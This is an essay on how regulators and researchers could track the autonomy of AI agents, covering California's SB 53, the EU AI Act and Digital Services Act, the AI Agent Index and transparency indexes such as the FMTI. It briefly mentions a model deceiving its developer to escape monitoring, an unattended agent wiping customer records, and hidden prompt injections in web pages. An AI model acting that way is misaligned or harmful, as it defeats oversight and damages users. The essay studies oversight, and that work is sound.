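The proposals can also change a lot in a few months. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original bill in July. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports. The December version would not override them. Outside Congress, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that voluntary transparency is limited to what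 companies allow and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

### California's reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required some reporting since 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. When SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted it among three state proposals that relied more on published safety protocols than on liability.

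Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft from June would have dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out deception.

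SB 53 addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". But the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would have nothing to report if its unattended agent wiped a small firm's customer records. A regulator could therefore receive no reports for years even if people almost entirely stopped supervising agents.

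The quarterly summaries are more promising for tracking a trend because developers submit them whether or not anything has gone wrong. But at present each developer decides what evidence goes into its assessment, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined account of incidents each year, but it has no similar duty for the summaries.

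### The EU's powers over models

The EU also relies heavily on documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus across state and international rules that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds compulsory access. It gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

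Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and the UK institute have no comparable power over a developer that refuses to cooperate.

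The phrase "any further information" could arguably cover usage data. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce those risks. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If one of these developers told the AI Office that human approval kept its agent safe, the office could reasonably ask how often users switched approval off. But each request must help the office assess compliance, so Article 91 is better suited to occasional questions than to collecting data every month.

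The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to continuous monitoring. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to monitor their riskiest models after release, including inside their own products. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing logs and metadata in ways that protect privacy. It also lists the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk that developers should consider.

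A developer could therefore meet the commitment by tracking auto-approve rates, but bug reports and a user forum would also be enough. The results go into a report on each model, and signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office gets the full report, and the public gets at most a summary. If the office asked every signatory for the same few figures on supervision in each update, it would have a twice-yearly series covering most leading American developers, though not Meta.

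### High-risk systems and their logs

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of the autonomy that AI systems exercise in its rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for choosing job applicants, scoring credit and helping to run critical infrastructure. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Other articles require that the system log events automatically and that the organisation using it assign competent people to oversee it. The provider must give the authorities any logs it controls if they make a reasoned request.

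Suppose an employer uses an agent to reject weak job applications. If the agent's logs record when a recruiter opens a rejected application and when a recruiter reverses a rejection, an authority could calculate each year how often both happen. A steady fall in the share of rejected applications that recruiters open would show that the employer was handing more of the work to the agent. The authority would have to specify the two events itself, because the Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system but sets no common measure of supervision.

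These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts. Even then, coverage will be narrow, because neither an ordinary coding agent nor an assistant that answers email is a high-risk system.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

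Usage data could go to outside researchers instead of a government. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets them obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show how the team will protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, or how well a company is reducing them.

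If the coordinator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it lacks the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The company must propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide. For sensitive data, the researcher may have to work in a secure environment from which only approved results can leave.

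A similar law for agents could let a university team request the monthly share of coding sessions that ran on auto-approve, broken down by account age. Unlike in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, a public official would make the final decision about what the company shares, after hearing its objections.

The Digital Services Act also shows how slow compulsory access can be. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Internal data will probably cause more disputes. The law grants access for individual projects, and researchers have no duty to repeat a study, so a long data series would need a public body to fund the same request every year. The Act would also need amending to cover an agent in a code editor, which is neither an online platform nor a search engine.

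### What compulsion would cost

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to usage statistics than to inspections of source code, because an auto-approve rate reveals little about how a model works, though it may reveal how well a product is selling. Suppose developer A has 10 million sessions, 3 million of them unsupervised, and developer B has 2 million, 1.2 million of them unsupervised. The combined rate is 35%. If a regulator publishes that rate and the total of 12 million sessions, A can subtract its own figures and learn both B's volume and its 60% rate. A cannot work out either figure from the 35% alone. The regulator still needs each company's volume to calculate the combined rate, so the law would have to require it to keep those volumes confidential.

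The danger to users is that a government holding transcripts of millions of people's conversations with agents could search them for purposes unrelated to autonomy. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would attract attackers. Customers' code or medical questions would attract them at least as much. Tracking autonomy does not require names or full conversations, so developers could calculate the statistics themselves and submit only totals, while an inspector checked the method and a small sample on the company's premises. This is slower than copying the data.

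Companies probably report more candidly when rivals and reporters cannot read every submission, and confidentiality also keeps detailed accounts of successful attacks from people who could use them. Neither reason justifies withholding a seven-page framework or an industry-wide average. California's rule for incidents is a better compromise because it keeps the reports confidential but provides for a public annual summary.

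Continuous access is harder to secure. In under three years, American policy went from Biden's order to its repeal, and then to case-by-case decisions on model releases. Conner notes that the administration reviewing Anthropic's models was also fighting in court to label the company a supply chain risk. Such a dispute gives a developer reason to share as little as possible with the government, and readers reason to doubt what the government says about the developer. Statutes last longer than executive orders, although the EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months just before they were due to apply.

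A narrow duty to report statistics might survive such changes better than a power to block models, because less depends on it. Officials already receive the EU's model reports and California's quarterly summaries on a schedule. Adding fixed counts of auto-approved and interrupted sessions to these documents would be little extra work for developers. The gaps in developers' logs would remain, because they cannot report data they do not have.

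## The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index is a catalogue by academics at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard Law School and several other institutions. It relies mostly on documents that companies publish, which outside researchers can read without the companies' consent or a legal order. Its second edition came out in February 2026 and describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. It gives each product an autonomy level, so it addresses permitted autonomy more directly than model tests or download counts do, but only as far as companies have documented it.

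### From 95 candidates to 30 products

Staufer and colleagues used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents and collected 95 candidates. They checked the list against the 2024 edition and two other catalogues, and consulted two experts on Chinese products. To get into the index, a product had to pass three tests:

- Agency: it meets the index's definition of an agent, which in practice means working at level 2 or above on Feng and colleagues' scale, making at least three tool calls on its own and being able to change things on a computer.
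- Impact: it attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or appears on one of several lists of leading AI developers.
- Practicality: it is publicly available, needs no software engineering to set up and can do general-purpose work.

The rule about general-purpose work excluded GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but not Claude Code, because Claude Code can do many other jobs by writing and running programs. The agency test matters more for tracking autonomy, because an index of products selected partly for their autonomy cannot show how autonomous AI products are in general. If half of the world's chatbots became agents next year, more products would qualify, but the typical level of autonomy in the index might not change.

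Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. Four of the fields record the evidence for the impact test, and the rest cover topics such as the product's tools, approval rules and safety tests. Each researcher took certain fields and filled them in for all 30 products, which helps keep the autonomy levels consistent across products. It helps less with keeping them consistent between editions, because someone else may assign the levels next time.

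The researchers used documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and terms of service. They opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements, covering less than 3% of the fields, by discussion. However, a reviewer who starts from a finished entry will probably disagree less often than one who fills it in from scratch. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 search the web to find errors in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand.

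On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. The Christmas and New Year holidays fell in that period, which probably reduced responses. The response rate was 23%, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Most entries therefore contain what outsiders could find, without confirmation from the company.

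### Autonomy by type of product

Staufer and colleagues divide the products into three categories, which differ in both their autonomy and their safety documentation.

| Category | Products | Usual autonomy levels | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

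A chat product typically carries out one set of actions and waits for the next message. A browser agent keeps going until it finishes the task, so the user has little chance to redirect it. With enterprise products, an employee first designs the agent, often by arranging steps on a visual canvas with some help from AI. A new email or a change in a database can then trigger the agent with nobody present. An observer who watched only the design stage would conclude that people closely control these products.

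The range for chat products describes ordinary assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The same category includes ChatGPT Agent, at levels 2 to 4, and Claude Code, at levels 1 to 4. These ranges are accurate because users can run either product in several ways, but they are so wide that a large change may not alter them. In December 2025, Claude Code's entry gave level 4 as the maximum because users could switch on auto-approve. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on some plans eight months later, many more users could reach that level without choosing it, but "1 to 4" would still have been accurate. The index's separate field for approval requirements would have changed. Recording the default and maximum levels separately would make such changes easier to follow.

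The top of the scale is also unclear. Feng and colleagues give the level 5 user an emergency off-switch, but the index's guide for annotators says that level 5 users have no way to be involved. Two careful annotators could therefore assign different levels to an agent whose only user control is a stop button.

Other fields describe those controls. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They found none for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx or n8n, all of which can run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve products either give users no usage monitoring or only notify them when they reach a limit. This is a problem for any plan to collect figures on supervision from customers, some of whom may have no convenient record to report.

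### Safety fields and what fills them

The index has eight safety fields per product, on subjects such as containment, internal evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. Across all 30 products, 135 of the 240 safety fields contain no information. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information on outside testing for 23. Thirteen products reach what the AI Agent Index calls frontier levels of autonomy, and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

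Testing the underlying model cannot replace such evaluations. Most of the 30 products run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, but each company adds its own tools, memory and permissions. A model that safely answers questions about invoices may behave differently when a product lets it pay invoices.

A completed field can also contain weak evidence. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but several of them refer to the system card for its model, Opus 4.5. For internal results, the entry cites a section of that card on agentic misuse. The annotators were normally supposed to exclude tests of a model alone, so they presumably judged this section close enough to a test of an agent, but a stricter annotator might have left the field empty. Seven products have something in the field for outside testing, but Staufer and colleagues count documented testing for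 only three.

The totals have already changed once. According to a February 2026 press release from the University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the researchers found no information for 198 of the 1,350 fields. In the revised paper, the number is 227. The share of empty safety fields rose from 63% to 66% for enterprise products and fell from 64% to 60% for browser agents, so enterprise products replaced browser agents as the category with the highest share. The number of products with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight.

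Both versions describe the same 30 products on the same date, so none of these differences reflects a change in the market. The corrections presumably made the index more accurate, but they also show how large the measurement error can be. If the next edition again has 1,350 fields and 198 are empty, the number of gaps will be the same as the February figure but 13% lower than in the revised paper. The ranking of categories is especially sensitive to such errors because there are only five browser agents, so filling or emptying one field moves their share by 2.5 percentage points.

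### When a company publishes nothing

An empty field could mean that a company never tested its agent, or that it kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed that something does not exist. Only one of the five products from Chinese companies has a published safety framework. Two native speakers of Chinese checked for documents in Mandarin, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the companies may have safety practices that they do not publish.

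The distinction matters even more when measuring a trend, because better documentation can look like greater autonomy. If ten of the 30 products let an agent send emails without approval, but only four of the ten companies document this, a count based on documentation would be four. If four more of those companies documented it over the next year, the count would rise to eight, although no product had changed.

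Reporting the unknown cases would prevent this mistake. In the first year, four products definitely permit unapproved emails and six are unknown, so the true number is between four and ten. In the second year, it is between eight and ten. These ranges overlap, so the documents do not show a rise. Readers can calculate the ranges from the index's codes, but not from a headline count of documented cases.

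Companies could also fill the gaps without revealing much, for example by writing a vague paragraph on "robust human oversight" to get a better score. In *The AI Agent Index*, the paper on the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) warned that developers might respond to an index with perfunctory or selective disclosure. This was partly why they didn't turn their results into scores.

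### Comet in the catalogue and in use

The AI Agent Index's entry for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, shows how much a reader can learn from public sources. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 and advertised it for tasks ranging from sorting an inbox to ordering groceries. The agent works inside the user's browser, which changes colour while it is active, and a sidebar lists its actions. The annotators put it at autonomy levels 4 to 5 because the user has little opportunity to take over or give feedback during a task. They marked four of the entry's eight safety fields "None found": containment, internal safety results, outside testing and benchmark performance. The other four list defences against malicious instructions hidden in web pages, Perplexity's testing for such attacks, a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, and security problems that outsiders found.

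That is useful to a company deciding whether to allow Comet on its staff's computers. It also gives a regulator a list of questions to ask Perplexity.

The Comet entry is weakest on approvals. The annotators could not decide between levels 4 and 5 because they had not seen Comet ask for permission. They marked the field for approval requirements "Not applicable", although they did not know the answer and their guide offers "UNSURE" for such cases. Yet Staufer and colleagues write in the paper that Comet proceeds autonomously once started, unlike ChatGPT Agent, which asks before sensitive steps such as a checkout. They also write that Comet offers no means of user involvement during a task, although the entry says that the user can pause or stop it at any time. Both statements can be true if "involvement" means steering, but a reader comparing two editions of the index would need to know which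 meaning the annotators used.

A researcher could resolve much of this by telling Comet to buy a cheap item, send an email and delete a file, and noting whether it asks for approval first. The index's rule against experiments keeps the method quick and consistent across 30 products, but it leaves the most important fact about Comet's permitted autonomy uncertain.

Even a complete and accurate entry would not show how people use the product. The index records that Perplexity's product has a stop button, but only Perplexity's logs could show how often users press it. The logs could also show how many tasks end in a purchase, and how often the user had switched to another tab by the time of the purchase.

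Websites often cannot recognise Comet, so it is hard for them to count what it does. Its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, and outsiders report that it identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products imitate normal browsing in this way and that only seven publish stable identifiers that a website could check. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically. If the others did the same, large websites could count visits by agents without anyone reading a transcript, although the counts wouldn't show whether a person had approved each purchase.

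Another gap is that the index's autonomy levels don't reflect how many customers use each setting. HubSpot Breeze is a platform on which companies build agents for sales and customer records. By default, Breeze agents need approval for their actions, but agents triggered automatically by an event can work without it. Staufer and colleagues therefore rate deployed Breeze agents as high as level 5. If 900 of 1,000 customers kept the approval requirement, most use would be closely supervised, at least nominally. If only 500 kept it a year later, five times as many customers would be running agents without approval, but the rating would still be level 5. Conversely, if HubSpot removed an automatic mode that hardly anyone used, the product's level would drop with almost no effect on actual supervision.

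### The break between the 2024 and 2025 editions

The first edition, by Casper and colleagues, describes systems available at the end of 2024. Almost everything about the method changed for the 2025 edition, so comparing the two does not give a reliable two-year trend.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 67 systems | 30 products |
| Entries from academic groups | 18 | None |
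| Platforms for building agents | Mostly excluded | Included |
| Fields per entry | 33 | 45 |
| Autonomy level | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Response rate | 36% | 23% |

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a web page on the 2025 edition's methods and findings, lists rising autonomy levels among the key findings. Comparing the two editions cannot show a rise, because Casper and colleagues did not assign autonomy levels in the earlier one. As evidence, the page gives the number of recent releases and the autonomy levels in each category at the end of 2025, but neither compares autonomy at two dates.

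Arranging the 2025 edition's products by release date would not show a reliable trend, because the researchers rated each product as it was in December 2025. ChatGPT's entry, for example, reflects features that OpenAI added years after the 2022 release. The edition also leaves out products that companies withdrew before the end of 2025. Comet and its competitors are recent, so people quite likely had a larger number of highly autonomous products to choose from in 2025 than in 2023. The index is better evidence for that than for how much the typical product's autonomy has risen.

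Differences in the samples would make the two editions hard to compare even if both had recorded levels. In the first, 50 of the 67 systems were agents for software engineering or computer use. It generally left out platforms for building agents unless they came with a qualifying agent of their own. The second includes 13 enterprise products, most of which are such platforms, and they can reach level 5 once deployed. Adding them would raise the average level even if no product had changed. For example, Casper and colleagues excluded IBM's WatsonX as not meaningfully more agentic than a version of ChatGPT, while the 2025 edition includes the related watsonx Orchestrate. IBM may well have made its products more autonomous in between, but the rules for inclusion also changed. Devin, a coding agent that Casper and colleagues cite as a real-world example, was a candidate for the 2025 edition but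 is not among the 30 included, probably because the new rules exclude tools that only write code.

The safety figures have the same problem. Casper and colleagues found public information on internal safety evaluations for five of 67 systems, or 7.5%. In 2025, 25 of 30 products had no internal safety results, leaving five, or 16.7%. The share more than doubled while the number stayed at five. Dropping the academic projects explains part of this. If all five of the 2024 systems came from companies, the share among the 49 company systems was already 10.2%. The rest could reflect the new focus on prominent companies, which tend to publish more, or the different wording of the fields. The researchers kept nine of the 33 original fields unaltered, deleted eight, modified, split or merged the others, and added 16 new ones.

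Some comparisons between the editions are still fair. In both, companies published much more about what their agents can do than about how they tested them for safety. In 2024, 70% of systems had public documentation and 49% had public code, but fewer than 10% had information on either internal or external safety evaluations. This imbalance probably isn't due to either edition's rules, since it appears in two quite different samples, but we can't tell from them whether it grew or shrank. Readers can also compare products that appear in both editions on the nine unchanged fields. Both teams archived their web sources, so someone could also use the 2024 pages to assign autonomy levels by the 2025 definitions.

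### Coverage and independence

The index covers a wider range of companies than any developer's logs, but it does not measure how much each product is used. It gives Claude Code, which has a very large user base, the same weight as a platform with a few thousand customers. A finding that half of the products permit level 5 would therefore not show what share of work agents do at that level. The researchers recorded search volumes, which could serve as rough weights, but they acknowledge that these favour consumer products over enterprise ones.

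The Index also omits agents that companies use only internally. These include agents that a bank or hospital builds for itself and systems inside the leading AI developers, which Staufer and colleagues describe as much more opaque than public products. The inclusion rules also exclude specialised products, such as agents for legal work, even when anyone can buy them. An employer could hand over a great deal of consequential work to such systems without changing any of the Index's fields.

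The index's main strength is its independence. Companies could suggest corrections, but the researchers decided what to publish, and no company could remove an entry. They also released the full dataset, so others can check the sources and recount the results. A small weakness is that they keep their correspondence with companies confidential, so readers cannot tell which entries changed at a company's request. A larger weakness is that companies control the source material. If Perplexity deleted its help pages, the researchers would still have archived copies for 2025 but much less information for the next edition.

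The AI Agent Index poses very little privacy risk because the researchers collected no records of anyone's use. Without those records, the index is easy to share and repeat, but it provides no information on exercised autonomy.

The index lags behind the products it describes. In late August 2026, its website still showed the *2025 Edition*, which covers 30 products, and there has been no sign of a newer edition since. The researchers accept corrections all year, but these only fix errors in the descriptions of products as of December 2025. The edition therefore has no entry for OpenClaw, which attracted wide attention in early 2026, and it predates the change to Claude Code's default. If the third edition follows the pattern of the first two, it will describe products at the end of 2026 and appear early in 2027.

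A government could collect the same information more reliably by requiring companies to submit it. Casper and colleagues suggested that regulators or standards bodies maintain indexes of this kind, and China may be moving toward such a system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. If registration were compulsory, a blank field would mean that a company had failed to file something, which is much easier to interpret than "None found". But the Singapore document doesn't list approval settings among these items, so the platform would need at least one more field to track permitted autonomy.

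## Keeping independent indexes going for years

An index can show a trend only if someone keeps producing it under comparable rules. The AI Agent Index does not yet meet this condition. It relies on research stipends, and most of its rules changed after one edition. Teams that run older indexes of technology companies have already dealt with most of the problems it is likely to face.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

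The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores how much AI developers disclose about their main models. University researchers produce it, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts it. It does not measure autonomy. Its closest indicators concern usage data, such as how much people use a model, and companies earned only 25% of the points for those in 2025. Still, very few other records of AI companies have reached three editions, and the researchers publish enough detail for readers to work out why the scores changed.

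*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much computing power it used in the final training run. Two researchers score each indicator separately and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores. The researchers send each company its draft scores, and the company can correct them or disclose more.

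That last step has a large effect on scores. In 2025 companies clarified or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points between draft and publication, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort its staff put into the exchange.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Evidence | Indicators |
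|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports written by the companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 company reports, 6 by the researchers | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in how the researchers collected evidence. They asked companies to write reports addressing every indicator, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public learned more, but the rise is weak evidence that companies had become more willing to disclose information unprompted.

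### Why the average fell in 2025

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which includes CRFM, announced the third edition under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) later described a 31% collapse and blamed leading developers for withholding information. The detailed scores support a weaker conclusion.

Much of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies from the 2024 edition, which had averaged about 63 points, were not in the 2025 one. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Comparing the same companies in both years gives a much smaller drop:

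| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Researchers working from public documents will miss facts that only the company knows, so some of the points those two companies lost may reflect the change in method. Without them, the drop is 1.9 points, much smaller than the 9.7 points that companies gained on average by responding to their drafts.

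An average also hides large changes in opposite directions. Among the seven, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Five of the seven scored lower than before.

Even these comparisons mix old and new indicators. The researchers made some indicators stricter. A vague description of what a model can do used to earn a point, but a company must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. For instance, a company that doesn't know its energy use can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does.

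The best evidence that companies changed their conduct comes from individual disclosures. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also looked at how disclosures changed on the nine unaltered indicators, but they give examples rather than an average. An average would be the fairest comparison available, though a rough one, because with only nine indicators each would be worth 11 points out of 100. Some companies clearly became more secretive, but we can't tell from the published averages how much the industry as a whole did.

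### Four other records

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year, and the July 2026 edition was the fourth. Its staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts assign the grades. For the fourth edition, the staff kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added two, both in the same domain, so the indicators in the other five domains stayed the same.

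The grades are less stable than the indicators because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and one member of the panel was new in 2026. A company could move from D to D+ because it improved or because the panel judged the same practices differently. The index handles new companies well, though, because it emphasises each company's grade rather than an industry average. Adding Mistral, which came last, would have lowered that average from 1.39 to 1.27 on the index's 4.3-point scale, even with no change at the other eight companies.

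Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, by himself and launched it in April 2024 with no funding or institution behind it. A year later he replaced the scorecard and, as he wrote in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, redid the content from scratch. That probably made it better, but the new scores didn't continue the old series. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to 15 September 2025, and Stein-Perlman has since moved on to researching donation opportunities. The institute's staff reuse his list of companies' safety research in their own index and add newer papers.

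Stanford's AI Index is an annual report of AI statistics, many of them taken from other people's work. It had 23 authors in 2025 and appeared again in 2026. It can only be as consistent as the series it reprints. The 2026 edition repeats the FMTI's fall from 58 to 40, and Foxxe Labs' account of that edition doesn't mention the FMTI's new indicators or companies.

The oldest of these records comes from outside AI. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), founded in 2013, scores technology and telecom companies on how their policies affect privacy and free expression. Its first index covered 16 companies in 2015, and by 2019 the number had grown to 24, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights*. RDR's founder, Rebecca MacKinnon, left in 2021 (Biddle, 2021, *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*), and the index continued without her.

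RDR has also changed hosts twice. It began at New America, an American think tank, and moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024, as the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America* explains. About two years later it became independent, with the design nonprofit Superbloom providing a legal and financial home as its fiscal sponsor. The first index after that move covers 12 telecom companies, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026).

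| Record | Who does the work | Host and money | Latest edition or update |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | University researchers | Stanford's CRFM, which has partnerships with Google and IBM | December 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Institute staff and seven outside experts | Future of Life Institute | July 2026 |
| AI Index | A team of 23 authors in 2025 | Stanford University | 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | No host or funding at its launch | September 2025 |
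| Ranking Digital Rights | A small staff, a research partner and a network of researchers | Superbloom; donations and a legal award, but no corporate money | June 2026 |

RDR survived, but it publishes less often. Its 2025 edition was the first on big technology companies in three years, and its 2026 edition was the first on telecom companies since 2022. RDR found that companies had become less open about government censorship demands, but two editions four years apart can't show when that happened. An index of agents published this rarely could miss several changes to a product's approval settings between editions.

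### What interrupts a series

Research grants usually fund projects with an end date, but tracking a trend requires funding for as long as the tracking continues. The third FMTI took its team a year, so a two-year grant would cover two editions at that pace. Indexes that rely on student labour can also lose expertise, because a doctoral student who helps design an index and knows how the team decided borderline cases may have graduated by the fourth edition. Keeping written records of those decisions takes little effort and would help the next person score the same way.

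Software can reduce the work. The FMTI team built an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not written reports. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. People still had to check its results, some of which only looked relevant. The agent also ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was one of the six companies. Replacing the model between editions could change how much evidence the search finds, so index maintainers should run the old and new models side by side, as they would with a new classifier.

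Staff also leave for the companies they have been scoring. Kevin Klyman, one of the FMTI's lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. The team had finalised its scores by then, he took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. This was a sensible way to handle it, but AI companies hire from the same small group of experts that indexes depend on, so moves like his will happen again.

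Companies can also stop answering. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, but only 30% did in 2025. One that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The number of responses can stay the same even when a company drops out. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that five companies answered the AI Safety Index's survey for the winter 2025 edition. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them.

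A transparency index is partly meant to measure whether companies answer its questions. In an autonomy index, a company that stops answering only leaves missing data. Ignoring a questionnaire about an agent's approval settings does not make the agent more autonomous, so the company's score on that subject should not change.

Companies also edit or delete the web pages that researchers use as evidence. If an index saves only a link to a help page, nobody can later check whether a score changed because a setting changed or because the earlier score was wrong. The FMTI team publishes the full reports behind its scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence sheets and links to an archived copy of the model ranking it used to choose companies.

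Products are harder to follow than companies. Between the last two editions of the FMTI, Amazon's main model changed from Titan to Nova and AI21 Labs' from Jurassic-2 to Jamba. The index scores each company's flagship at the time, which keeps the series going when models are replaced. Mistral's flagship was an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so its score partly reflects a different choice of product.

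For agents, this problem can create a false trend. Suppose a company merges a chatbot at autonomy level 2 and a browser agent at level 5 into one product at levels 2 to 5. In an index that records each product's maximum level, the company's average would rise from 3.5 to 5, although users can do exactly what they could before. Researchers can avoid this by recording which products a new one replaces and keeping a separate entry for each mode.

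### Funders and hosts with a stake

IBM, which has a partnership with CRFM, received the highest score in the FMTI's history. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnership and state that such ties did not affect the results. IBM's score can be explained by its detailed answers to almost every question, which are published for readers to check. The team's conflict-of-interest statement also lists each author's past ties to the companies. It does not name the project's funders, though they would be easy to add.

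The AI Index has a similar connection. The FMTI team thanks Yoav Shoham, one of the index's authors in 2025, as a contact at AI21 Labs. This shows how often people who know enough to measure AI companies also work with them, though it is not evidence of bias.

RDR avoids much of this problem because it accepts no money from technology giants or other corporations, according to its fundraising page, *Ranking Digital Rights*. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, its four staff describe the pressure on groups like theirs to accept such money at a time when many have lost funding. After becoming independent, RDR received what it calls a major award from a data breach settlement, but court settlements are too unpredictable to plan a series of annual editions around.

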